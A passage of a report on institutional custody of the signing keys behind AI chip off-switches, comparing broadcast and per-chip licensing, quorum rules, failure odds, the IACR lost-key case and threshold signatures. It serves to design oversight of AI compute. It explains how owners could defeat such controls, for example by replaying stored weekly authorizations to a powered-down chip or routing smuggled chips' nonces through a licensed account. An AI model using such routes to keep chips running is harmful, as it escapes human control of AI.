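# Operational capacity needed to custody AI chip authorization keys

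## What an authorization key for AI chips does

An authorization key for AI chips is a secret number whose holder can issue the short-lived permissions that the chips need to keep running. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed one way to use such keys in *d/acc* (January 2025), an essay on steering technology towards defence. Industrial-scale AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it gets three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. If any of the three declines to sign, signs late or has lost its key, the hardware stops.

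Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available compute (the processing power that AI needs) by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical period, to give people time to prepare. He does not aim for 100%, because that would require putting kill switches in consumer laptops and forcing harsh measures on small countries. He also expects the nuisance of going online for a weekly signature to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices. He would start with legal liability for harm and turn to hardware only if convinced that the world needed something stronger. He describes both as stopgaps, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

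The signatures in this scheme don't name a device, so a signature that keeps one machine running keeps all of them running. Buterin regards this as a main attraction. Laws that order a shutdown tend to acquire exemptions, especially for armed forces, and a signature that works on every machine leaves no practical way to exempt anyone. However, the three bodies could still sign and then privately give the signatures to one favoured owner. Buterin mentions an optional addition that would prevent this, in which the hardware would require a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else) that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger. Any owner could then copy the signatures.

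### Keys and signatures

A digital signature depends on two numbers, a private key and a public key, that a computer generates together. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone. To sign a message, the signer runs a calculation on the message and the private key to produce a short string of data called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key with today's computers, although a large enough quantum computer could do it for the signature methods in common use.

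A valid signature proves only that someone with access to the private key made it. A chip that checks signatures will accept one from a thief, or from an official acting under threat, just as it accepts one from an official acting lawfully. Any assurance that a signature should have been made has to come from the institution that holds the key.

Such institutions usually keep a valuable private key in a hardware security module (HSM) rather than an ordinary file. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs messages internally, and a laboratory has usually certified it to a published standard. Staff send the module a message and get a signature back, and in normal operation the key never leaves the device in readable form. This makes the key hard to copy, but it gives much less protection against a person with valid credentials who submits a message that should not be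 signed.

In this report, an *authorization* is one signed message that lets chips run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. A *custodian* is an institution that holds an authorization key or a share of one.

### From random number to running chip

Buterin gave no circuit design. The most detailed one comes from James Petrie, who had earlier described a version in firmware, the low-level software built into a device. In the firmware version, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), a regulator signs licences that each grant one chip an allowance of clock cycles, and the firmware contains the regulator's public key. This version could be deployed quickly because it uses security hardware that chips already have, but a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip may need to defeat only one mechanism.

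Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces that one mechanism with thousands. Small circuits, which he calls security blocks, sit throughout the processor. Each controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data packets, and each seeks its own permission. The cycle for one block runs like this:

1. The chip powers on and the block's usage allowance starts at zero.
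2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, a nonce (a number meant for a single use).
3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and exports them, probably through the owner's own computers, to the authorizer.
4. The authorizer signs each nonce with the private key. The signed reply is a licence, valid for that nonce alone.
5. The block checks the licence against a public key fixed in its circuitry and against the nonce it generated. If both match, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
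6. Every operation that the block permits takes one off the allowance. At zero the block stops performing its operation, and the chip's results become useless.

The nonce changes with each request, so an owner cannot use the same licence twice. Tampering with anything outside the block does not help the owner, because the block accepts only a valid signature on the right nonce. The block needs only a public key, so the chip contains no secret to extract. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks one by one without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

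Fixing the public key in the circuitry protects it from later tampering, but it also ties the custodian to the matching private key for as long as the chips are in use. A custodian that loses control of the private key cannot replace it unless the designers included spare keys from the start.

A permission that lapses is more complicated than a stop command, but it works even on a chip that no one can reach. Petrie argues that no one can reliably deliver a stop command to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. The owner who most needs stopping is also the one who will disconnect it. If the chip needs a permission that lapses, an owner who blocks all communication also blocks the renewal, and the chip halts when the permission runs out. Engineers call such a device a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding down.

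A custodian with a stop command could do nothing for years and still be ready, but one that issues lapsing permissions has to perform correctly in every period. Its own power cuts, strikes and lost passwords have the same effect on the chips as a deliberate refusal. Petrie's paper lists theft of the key, destruction of the key and loss of the network as threats, and he suggests licences that stay valid for days to protect against network loss. Longer licences give the custodian more time to recover from accidents, but they also let chips run for longer after someone has decided to stop them.

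### A few signatures a week, or 23,000 a second

Buterin's scheme uses *broadcast authorization*, in which one message is valid for every chip. Petrie's uses *per-chip authorization*, in which each message is valid only for the chip, or part of a chip, that requested it. The signers' work differs greatly between the two schemes.

A footnote in Petrie's paper gives the ingredients for an estimate, although he uses them for another purpose, which is to show that nonces will practically never repeat. He assumes 1,000 blocks on each chip, a million chips, and two licences per block per day. That comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 every second. (Petrie's own five-year total of 36 trillion licences is ten times too high, as the same assumptions give 3.65 trillion. The slip does not affect his argument about nonces, but anyone sizing a signing service should start from the daily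 figure.)

| Scheme | Signatures needed | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin: three bodies, weekly | 3 a week | one every 56 hours |
| Petrie: footnote assumptions | 2 billion a day | 23,000 a second |
| The same, with weekly licences | 1 billion a week | 1,650 a second |
| The same as the footnote, with 10,000 blocks per chip | 20 billion a day | 230,000 a second |

A million chips is also a reasonable assumption. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, so the million chips in the footnote would make up fewer than ten fleets of that size. The load grows in proportion to the number of chips.

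At three signatures a week, each body can keep its key in an HSM that is never connected to a network. Staff can meet in a locked room, read the message aloud, sign it and carry the result out by hand for publication. At thousands of signatures a second, the signing keys have to be in machines that are connected to a network day and night, at more than one site, and software has to approve the requests because there are too many for people to review. People can still set the software's rules and switch it off.

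Two design changes could partly reduce these numbers. A custodian could combine many nonces into one short digest and sign only that. This is a standard cryptographic technique, though Petrie does not describe it, and each block would need extra circuitry to check that its own nonce was included. An offline key could also certify temporary online keys, so that a thief who stole a temporary key could use it only until it expired. With either change, the custodian would still need a machine online to receive and answer the nonces, because they do not exist until the blocks generate them. Data volume is a smaller problem. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing nonces per chip, or some 20 gigabytes a day for a million chips sending them twice daily, but accepts that operators of data centres with no outside connection may dislike exporting any data.

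The extra work of authorizing chips individually lets a custodian choose which ones to stop. It can cut off one smuggled cluster and leave every hospital and bank running, which makes the scheme usable for enforcing export controls. A custodian of broadcast authorizations can only stop every chip at once, which is so disruptive that it may never happen. Buterin sees this all-or-nothing limit as protection against abuse. Which approach is better depends on whether one worries more about a custodian that favours some users over others or one that never dares to act.

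The custodian's ability to choose which chips to license is also limited, because a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it. The custodian sees only the nonce and the account that submitted it, so a licensed owner could submit nonces from smuggled chips along with its own. To prevent this, the custodian would need to keep a register of owners, count the chips each one holds, and cap each owner's licences to match. Petrie's alternative type of block, which builds its nonce from a permanent serial number and a counter, would help because a licence for one serial number is useless to any other block. With either type of block, a per-chip custodian, unlike a broadcast custodian, has to run something like a customer registry as well as a signing service.

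A broadcast message has to work on every chip, so it cannot contain a nonce from any of them, and something else must distinguish this week's message from last week's. A week number in the signed text is the obvious choice, but the chip would then have to know which week it is, and its owner controls the power supply and every outside source of the time. Buterin does not discuss this problem.

A counter solves part of this. The chip could record the highest week number it has accepted and refuse any authorization without a higher one. This requires memory that keeps the count when the power is off and prevents it from being lowered. Petrie describes suitable memory made of antifuses, which are bits that can be written only once. He allows 2,000 of them for daily licences over five years; weekly licences would need about 260. But if a chip spends a year in a warehouse while the custodians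 publish 52 weekly authorizations, and they then stop signing, the owner can feed the chip all 52 in order and run it for another year. To prevent this, the chip needs either a clock that runs when the power is off or a way to get a fresh reading from a trusted time service. The time service would be an online server, which broadcasting the authorizations was supposed to avoid. Petrie's firmware paper suggests comparing a chip's several hardware clocks to detect tampering. That should help if an owner slows one clock down, but less if the owner cuts the power.

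### Who signs and who decides

Neither design settles who has the right to stop the chips. Petrie puts the question outside the scope of his paper but mentions domestic regulators, or countries in an international agreement, as possible authorizers. Buterin's three international bodies appear to decide each week whether AI computing should continue and then produce the signatures themselves.

The *decision-maker* has the legal right to decide whether authorization continues, and the *custodian* holds the key. One institution may fill both roles, but a treaty council that meets four times a year is unlikely to operate secure hardware itself, and a company skilled at this has no obvious claim to make decisions about the future of AI.

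Once the decision-maker and the custodian are separate, the custodian needs a way to verify that instructions are genuine. It also needs a rule for what to do when no instruction arrives. If the decision-maker is deadlocked when the week's authorization expires, a custodian that signs only when instructed will halt the chips, while one that signs unless told not to will keep them running. The cryptography works equally well under both rules, so the law or treaty that sets up the scheme should specify which one applies. Without a written rule, the custodian would end up deciding for itself whether the chips keep running.

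### The position in late 2026

Nobody appears to have deployed an authorization key of this kind. In May 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* described research on hardware licensing for AI as "nascent". US legislators have since pursued two related ideas, tracking chips and requiring off-switches for AI systems, but neither would create a key that chips depend on.

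The Chip Security Act, the proposal furthest along, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them out of countries such as China. In early December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed that bill. The committee text of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware or hardware mechanisms as well as periodic on-site audits, and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The stated purpose is to verify whether someone has diverted a chip. Such a mechanism can show that a chip is in the wrong country,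 but it does not stop the chip from working there.

Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has become more open to tracking them. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. At the end of November, it announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes this as a notable change for a company that had long resisted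 tighter export controls. In August 2025, however, Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches into its chips, and agreeing to report a chip's location does not commit the company to a mechanism that can withhold permission to run.

The kill-switch bills in Congress concern AI developers and the systems they operate. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, but the developer would have to carry it out. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of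 up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also leave activation to the companies, but with no federal role. Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track it on 16 September, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Both bills rely on the developer's cooperation, so neither would affect someone running a stolen model on smuggled chips.

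In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a "hardwired" pause, an alternative to authorization keys. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that such chips could not advance the frontier even if stolen or smuggled abroad. Because the limit is in the circuitry, it needs no weekly signature, so there is no signer to rob or threaten. In the strictest version, which three of the researchers describe in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the chip has one approved model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) built into it.

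The plan gives up the power to halt chips, because an inference-only chip keeps running its approved model whatever anyone later learns about that model. Governments would also still have to find and supervise the training-capable chips already in use until replacements arrived. The plan may still need signatures, too. Wesley Holliday, another of the researchers, told Nautilus that designers could set the chips up to run only models that had passed safety standards. Unless the approved model is built into the silicon, someone has to vouch for each new model in a form the chip can check, most naturally a signature. Custodians would take that signing key out of its vault a few times a year, and a missed signing would delay a new model while the old ones kept running.

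## Two opposite failures and how many signers to require

A custodian can fail in two opposite ways. A *wrongful authorization* is a valid signature made when the decision-maker wanted the chips to stop, for example because an official was bribed. An *unwanted halt* happens when chips stop although the decision-maker wanted them to run, for example because of a power cut or a forgotten password. Many precautions against one make the other more likely. If signing requires three officers, each with their own key, a thief has to steal all three keys, but one officer falling ill can also prevent signing.

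Most failures of either sort are temporary. Under a weekly scheme, a wrongful authorization expires within days (although an AI system might do lasting damage in that time), and an unwanted halt ends when the custodian signs a new authorization. But both kinds of failure can also be permanent. As Petrie notes, someone who steals the authorization key can make unlimited valid licences, so the custodian can no longer stop the chips, and if someone destroys every copy of the key, the chips stop for good. The custodian can't recover from either unless the chips were built with spare keys.

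A destroyed key will be noticed at the next deadline, but a copied key may go unnoticed for years because the custodian keeps signing and the chips keep running as before. The decision-maker might learn of the theft only when it tries to halt the chips.

Petrie's remedies partly conflict. He suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against destruction. To guard against theft, he suggests requiring several parties to act together and using different keys for different batches of chips. But every backup gives a thief another target, as Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira point out in *REACTIVE* about the keys that protect electronic elections. Separate keys for each batch would limit the damage from one theft. In a broadcast scheme, though, they would also let the signers keep one batch running while the rest stopped, which is the kind of exemption Buterin wanted to make impossible.

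### The always/never problem in nuclear command

Armed forces with nuclear weapons have faced a similar pair of demands since early in the Cold War. Political leaders want the weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. His colleague Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, wrote that it required military commands to do the impossible.

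Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, for much tighter civilian control than ordinary weapons need. They describe how the three demands conflict in pre-delegation, where a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in defined circumstances. Eisenhower did this in 1957, and up to seven senior commanders held such authority at times between his presidency and Ford's. Pre-delegation meant that an enemy could not disarm the country by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. But a commander with this authority must have everything a valid launch order requires, so he could also issue an unauthorized order that looked genuine. Pre-delegation therefore serves "always" at the expense of "never" and of civilian control. Arceneaux argues that delegating early in a crisis also endangers stability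 between states.

An authorization custodian faces the same trade-off. It must always sign when the decision-maker wants chips to run and never sign when the decision-maker does not. The decision-maker's control over the custodian corresponds to civilian control. A custodian that makes signatures in advance to get through an emergency takes on the risk of pre-delegation, because whoever holds the stored signatures can release them after the decision-maker has said stop.

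Custody of chip keys differs from nuclear command in what happens when nobody acts. A nuclear weapon that receives no order stays where it is, so doing nothing is the cautious response to confusion. A chip that receives no authorization stops, so a confused custodian that does nothing has in effect ordered a halt. An enemy who silences the custodian therefore shuts down the computing that depends on it, whereas silencing a nuclear command leaves the weapons unused.

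The errors also differ in how reversible they are. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2019) identifies two disasters in launch decisions: a president who holds back out of uncertainty during a real attack, and one who responds to a false alarm with missiles that nobody can recall. A custodian can correct most of its mistakes within a week, but the theft or destruction of the key is as irreversible as a launch.

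A key custodian would also get more practice than nuclear forces do. As Feaver and Geers observe, the US military has always prepared for nuclear war but, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, has never fought one, so nobody knows how well the "always" side would work. A custodian that signs weekly would do its real job 52 times a year and would soon have a record to judge it by.

Nuclear command also offers little guidance on dividing a decision among independent institutions. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes the US president's authority to order nuclear use as unfettered, so one person can order an irreversible act. Buterin's proposal would instead require three bodies to agree every week for normal operation to continue.

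### Quorums and blocking sets

Under a *quorum* rule, written k of n, any k of the n key holders can sign by acting together. The chips can check several separate signatures, as in Buterin's scheme, or the holders can jointly make a single one, called a threshold signature. The *blocking set* is the smallest number of holders whose absence or refusal prevents signing. Signing fails when fewer than k holders remain, which first happens when n − k + 1 are missing.

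| Quorum | Holders who can authorize (k) | Holders who can halt (n − k + 1) | Absences that still allow signing (n − k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If k of n holders must sign to authorize chips, any n − k + 1 holders can halt authorization. These two thresholds add up to n + 1, so with a fixed set of holders, raising one lowers the other by the same amount, and raising both requires adding holders. The same thresholds apply to permanent failures. A thief who copies the keys of k holders can authorize chips indefinitely, and if n − k + 1 holders lose their keys beyond recovery, nobody can authorize chips again.

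If the quorum is half the holders or fewer, the chips can keep running without majority support. Under 3 of 7, for example, three holders can keep them running against the wishes of the other four. That may be acceptable in a scheme designed mainly to avoid accidental halts, but it is poorly suited to a pause button.

### How often each rule would miss a week

Suppose that each signer meets a weekly deadline with probability 99.9%, or about one miss in 19 years, and that signers fail independently. Under 3 of 3, a year without a miss requires all three signers to succeed in all 52 weeks, for a total of 156 successes. The probability of that is 0.999^156, or about 86%, so the scheme has about a 14% chance of missing at least one week in a year. A single signer would have about a 5% chance, so requiring two more equally reliable signers almost triples the risk.

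Under a 2-of-3 rule, signing fails only if at least two holders miss the same week. The probability of that is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million per week and roughly 0.016% over a year. The yearly risk is about 900 times higher under a 3-of-3 rule. To reduce that risk to 1%, each holder could miss only one week in about 300 years.

These figures treat each body as a single signer, but an institution can have a quorum of its own. Suppose that it appoints five officers, each available 95% of the time, and that any three can sign. The probability that at least three are available is

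10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 0.95⁵ ≈ 99.88%.

A body can therefore be nearly as reliable as the 99.9% assumed above even if each member is away one week in 20. Three such bodies under an outer rule of 3 of 3 would still have about a 17% chance of missing at least one week in a year. With seven officers and a 4-of-7 rule, each body reaches about 99.98% reliability, and the scheme's yearly risk drops to about 3%. Corrupt officers would also find it harder to sign, since it would take four of them in each body instead of three.

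Nesting changes how many people it takes to misuse the scheme. If three bodies must all sign, and each needs 3 of its 5 officers to do so, a wrongful authorization takes nine officers, three from each body, while three officers in the same body can cause an unwanted halt. These counts assume that officers act independently. A director who can give orders to all five officers in a body, or a court order addressed to the institution, bypasses the inner quorum and leaves only the outer one as protection.

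### When signers fail together

The very low figures above assume that signers miss weeks independently, but real signers may buy hardware from the same supplier, run the same software or sit in the same country. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that a tenth of each signer's missed weeks come from events that stop every signer at once, and that the rest are independent.

| Quorum | Chance of missing a week in a year, all failures independent | The same, with a tenth of failures shared |
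|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.016% | 0.53% |
| 3 of 7 | less than 1 in 100 billion | 0.52% |
| 5 of 9 | less than 1 in 100 billion | 0.52% |

The shared events raise the risk under 2 of 3 more than thirtyfold. They also remove nearly all the benefit of going from three holders to seven or nine, because the extra holders fail at the same time as the others. The risk under 3 of 3 falls very slightly, because some failures that would have happened in separate weeks now happen in the same week. If every failure were shared, all five rules would have the same 5.1% risk as a single signer. The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, but with any realistic figure, the shared events matter more than the number of holders once the rule allows for an absence or two.

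Shared causes can also produce wrongful authorizations. If enough holders to form a blocking set depend on the same supplier, state or piece of software, a failure there halts the chips. Whoever subverts it may be able to sign if the holders who depend on it make up a quorum. Suppose five custodians in a 5-of-9 scheme use hardware modules from one manufacturer. A faulty update from that manufacturer could halt the chips, and someone using a hidden back door in the modules could authorize them.

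If two of the three bodies are in the same country, its government could control both and, under a 2-of-3 rule, either halt or authorize the chips. Under a 3-of-3 rule, it could still halt them, as it could with only one body on its soil, but it could not authorize them without the third. An advantage of unanimity is that a wrongful authorization requires a cause common to all the signers.

Experience with election keys suggests that formally independent key holders often have little independence in practice. Benaloh and colleagues write that the trustees who hold such keys typically use identical software and press whatever buttons the administrator tells them to. Corrupted software could show each trustee what they expected while leaking every secret. Ideally, trained trustees would choose their own devices and software, but Benaloh and colleagues know of no current election that works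 this way. Election trustees are often members of the local public, whereas a well-funded international body could hire its own engineers. It would have to do so deliberately, though, because buying the same system as everyone else is cheaper.

### The argument for three of three

Buterin, in *d/acc*, asks for all three signatures without explaining why two would not be enough. The case for this rule is probably that halting should be easy, because failing to stop a dangerous AI system is worse than stopping a harmless one, and that continuing should need broad consent, because AI puts everyone at risk. It probably also assumes that each body is reliable, so a missing signature will nearly always be a refusal rather than an accident.

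The premise that halting should be easy depends on how much harm each error would do. Buterin argues that having the ability to pause would do little harm to developers until a critical moment came. That is true while the ability goes unused, but an accidental halt could stop most of the world's industrial AI computing until the missing body signed.

An invented example shows how much worse a missed halt must be than a needless one for 3 of 3 to be the better rule. Suppose each body judges independently, recognizes a real danger half the time, and raises a false alarm in 5% of years. When a real danger arises, 3 of 3 halts the chips 87.5% of the time, because one body that recognizes the danger is enough, while 2 of 3 halts them 50% of the time. But 3 of 3 also produces a needless halt in about 14% of years, against 0.7% for 2 of 3. If a real danger arises in one year out of a hundred, 3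 of 3 is better only if missing a needed halt is at least 36 times as bad as a needless halt. Anyone who thinks AI could disempower humanity will readily accept that ratio. The condition is harder to meet if the warning signs would be obvious. If each body recognizes a real danger 90% of the time, 2 of 3 already catches 97% of dangers, and the required ratio rises to about 500.

The premise about broad consent supports unanimity less than it seems to. Buterin wants limits that bind everyone equally, and 3 of 3 does ensure that no two bodies can overrule the third. But 7 of 9 would require the consent of seven bodies instead of three, and it would take three of them to halt the chips, so no single accident could do it. Broad consent is a reason for a large quorum, but it is a reason to require every signature only if each body represents someone whom none of the others can speak for. The obstacle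 to 7 of 9 is practical, since somebody would have to find nine bodies that the major powers accept and that don't all depend on the same few states and suppliers.

The reliability premise is the weakest, given the 14% figure. In 2025, an organization with unusual expertise tested a rule of this form.

### A lost key at the cryptographers' association

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is the main scholarly society for cryptographers. In 2025 it held an election for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). Members voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts each ballot. Three trustees each held a private key, and decrypting the result required all three. After voting closed in mid-November, two trustees supplied their part of the decryption. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could recover the result. The association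 called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement reproduced in Gutmann's (2025) mailing-list post, *When your security is too secure*.

The IACR voided the election and began a new one on 21 November, Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. It changed the rule to require 2 of 3 trustees, promised them clearer written procedures, and replaced Yung, who had resigned.

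The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the association's members apparently thought collusion was a much greater risk than locking themselves out. They had some reason to worry about collusion. Haber, Benaloh and Halevi (2010), who tried out the system for the association, judged in *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR* that insiders were more likely to attack than outsiders because insiders cared more about who won.

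Benaloh and colleagues had warned of a lockout before the loss. They described the method used in Helios, where decryption takes every key, as "even more fragile" than keeping a single key, because losing any one of them prevents a count. They also gave a simple remedy for three trustees sitting around a table, in which each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then hold all three keys, which changes the requirement from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3 with no extra mathematics.

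Readers of Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, soon noticed that the new 2-of-3 rule allows any two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One reader proposed 3 of 5, which still protects against any colluding pair and also survives two lost keys. Under the n + 1 rule, the IACR could protect itself against either colluding pairs or a lost key with three trustees, but it needed more trustees to do both.

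The case is some evidence of how often key holders fail. The IACR first voted through Helios in 2010 (Benaloh, Quisquater and Vaudenay, *IACR 2010 Election Report*, 2010). If it has held one election a year since then, with three trustees each time, one key holder in about 48 has failed. That is 2%, or 20 times the rate assumed for the weekly signers. But a single event can't establish a rate, and someone who uses a key every week should notice its loss sooner than someone who needs it once a year.

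The comparison has other limits. The trustees were decrypting, so the lost key made existing information unreadable. Losing a signing key would prevent new authorizations but leave old ones valid until they expired. The trustees were also individuals. One person's mistake should be much less likely to disable an international body with several officers and backups, so the case is stronger evidence against relying on three people with one copy each than against relying on three well-run institutions.

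The association lost only a month because it could generate new keys for a new election. An authorization custodian could not start again that way. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the permanent loss of one body's key would stop every chip for good, unless the designers had provided a fallback.

### The veto as the purpose

A defender of 3 of 3 can reply that the IACR never wanted to give a single trustee a veto over its elections, whereas a pause button might exist to give each body one. If two of the bodies come under the influence of governments racing to build more powerful AI, the third could still stop the race under 3 of 3, but not under 2 of 3. On this view, the scheme is meant to let any one body halt everything easily, so counting that as a defect begs the question.

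This is a good reply for deliberate refusals, but it doesn't justify accidental ones. Both stop the chips in the same way, so a body could disguise a refusal as a technical fault to avoid blame, or a fault as a deliberate refusal to avoid embarrassment. A scheme that relies on a veto would benefit from requiring each body to announce its refusals publicly.

Each body can also make accidents rarer without giving up its veto, by keeping spare copies of its own key or by using an inner quorum such as 4 of 7. Benaloh and colleagues point out that backups are less dangerous when decryption requires every trustee's key, because a thief who finds one backup still needs all the other keys. The same is true of signatures under a 3 of 3 rule. Requiring every body to sign, with generous redundancy inside each one, therefore answers most of the reliability objection. It doesn't answer the objection that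 anyone who can frighten, bribe or outlaw a single body also gains a veto.

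## Splitting signing power between holders

A custodian can put a rule such as 2 of 3 into effect in three ways.

With *separate signatures*, as in Buterin's scheme, each holder signs alone with its own private key. The chip stores every holder's public key and counts the valid signatures it receives.

With a *rebuilt key*, a technique called secret sharing divides one private key into shares. Any k shares can restore the key, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it. To sign, k holders bring their shares to one machine, which restores the key, signs with it and then erases it.

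A *threshold signature* also uses one private key divided into shares, but the holders never bring the shares together. Each holder computes part of a signature from its own share, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature.

| | Separate signatures | Rebuilt key | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | every holder's public key and a counting rule | one public key | one public key |
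| What a thief gets from one holder | one complete key, worth one vote | a share that is useless alone | a share that is useless alone |
| Does the whole key ever sit in one machine? | there is no single key | yes, at every signing | no, if the holders also create it jointly |
| Can outsiders see who signed? | yes | no | no |

Rebuilding a split key on one machine is reasonable for a backup needed perhaps once in ten years, but risky for weekly signing. Anyone who controls the machine during any of the year's 52 sessions can copy the key and from then on sign without the holders.

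Outsiders' ability to see who signed matters most when the chips stop. If each holder signs separately, anyone can see whose signature is missing, though not whether that holder refused or was unable to sign. A single joint signature hides this, so the public sees only that no authorization appeared, and the holders can blame one another.

### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. For a 2-of-3 rule, a dealer picks a line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. For a larger quorum of k holders, the dealer uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

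The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means dividing each result by the prime and keeping only the remainder. Real systems use primes of about 76 digits. With the prime 97, suppose that the secret is 42 and the dealer's random slope is 60:

- Holder 1 gets 42 + 60 × 1 = 102, which leaves 5.
- Holder 2 gets 42 + 60 × 2 = 162, which leaves 65.
- Holder 3 gets 42 + 60 × 3 = 222, which leaves 28.

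To restore the secret, holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by weights that depend only on which holders take part, here 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 97 is the same as multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The weights therefore become 50 and 48. Holder 1's part is 50 × 5 = 250, which leaves 56, and holder 3's part is 48 × 28 = 1,344, which leaves 83. The two parts add up to 139, which leaves 42, the secret.

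Holder 1 knows only that the line has height 5 at position 1. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 5, a secret of 1 with a slope of 4, and so on through all 97 possible secrets. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, a thief who steals only this share learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The dealer in this example knows the secret. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) write in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* that holders must trust the dealer to generate good random numbers, keep the secret confidential, and delete it after handing out the shares. The holders can check that their shares are consistent with one another, but they cannot check that the dealer deleted the secret. The key could keep the world's AI chips running, and a dealer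 who secretly kept a copy could use it alone, which would make the quorum pointless.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder acts as a dealer for a small secret of its own, and the key is the sum of these secrets. Suppose that the three holders choose the lines 10 + 20x, 30 + 15x and 2 + 25x, and send each other the values privately:

| | To holder 1 | To holder 2 | To holder 3 |
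|---|---|---|---|
| From holder 1 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| From holder 2 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| From holder 3 | 27 | 52 | 77 |
| Total, modulo 97 | 5 | 65 | 28 |

The totals are the same shares as before, and they belong to the same secret, 10 + 30 + 2 = 42, but no person or machine has calculated or held that number. Each holder also publishes a disguised version of its line so that the others can check the values they received. Adding up the disguised secrets gives the public key. A holder who waited to see everyone else's contribution could try to influence the public key, so protocols usually make each holder prove that it knows its own secret.

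Every holder has to take part in distributed key generation, and if one cheats or drops out, the group may have to start again. That is a minor problem before the chips exist, but the group can't start again once a manufacturer has built the public key into the circuitry. The custodian would therefore have to choose, equip and train the holders before the first chip design is final. Connolly and colleagues' specification doesn't cover distributed key generation, so the custodian would have to take the procedure from another source.

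### Signing with FROST

FROST is a threshold method for Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519. The Internet Research Task Force published FROST as RFC 9591. A single Schnorr signer picks a secret random number r and computes a public number c, the challenge, from the message, the public key and a disguised form of r. The signature contains z = r + c × (private key). Because this formula only multiplies the private key by a public number and adds r, each holder can compute it with their own parts of the key and r, and the results add up to z.

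A coordinator, who needs no secrets, runs two rounds:

1. Each participating holder generates two secret random numbers and sends their disguised forms, called commitments, to the coordinator. These numbers are also called nonces, but unlike the nonces that Petrie's chips export, they must stay secret.
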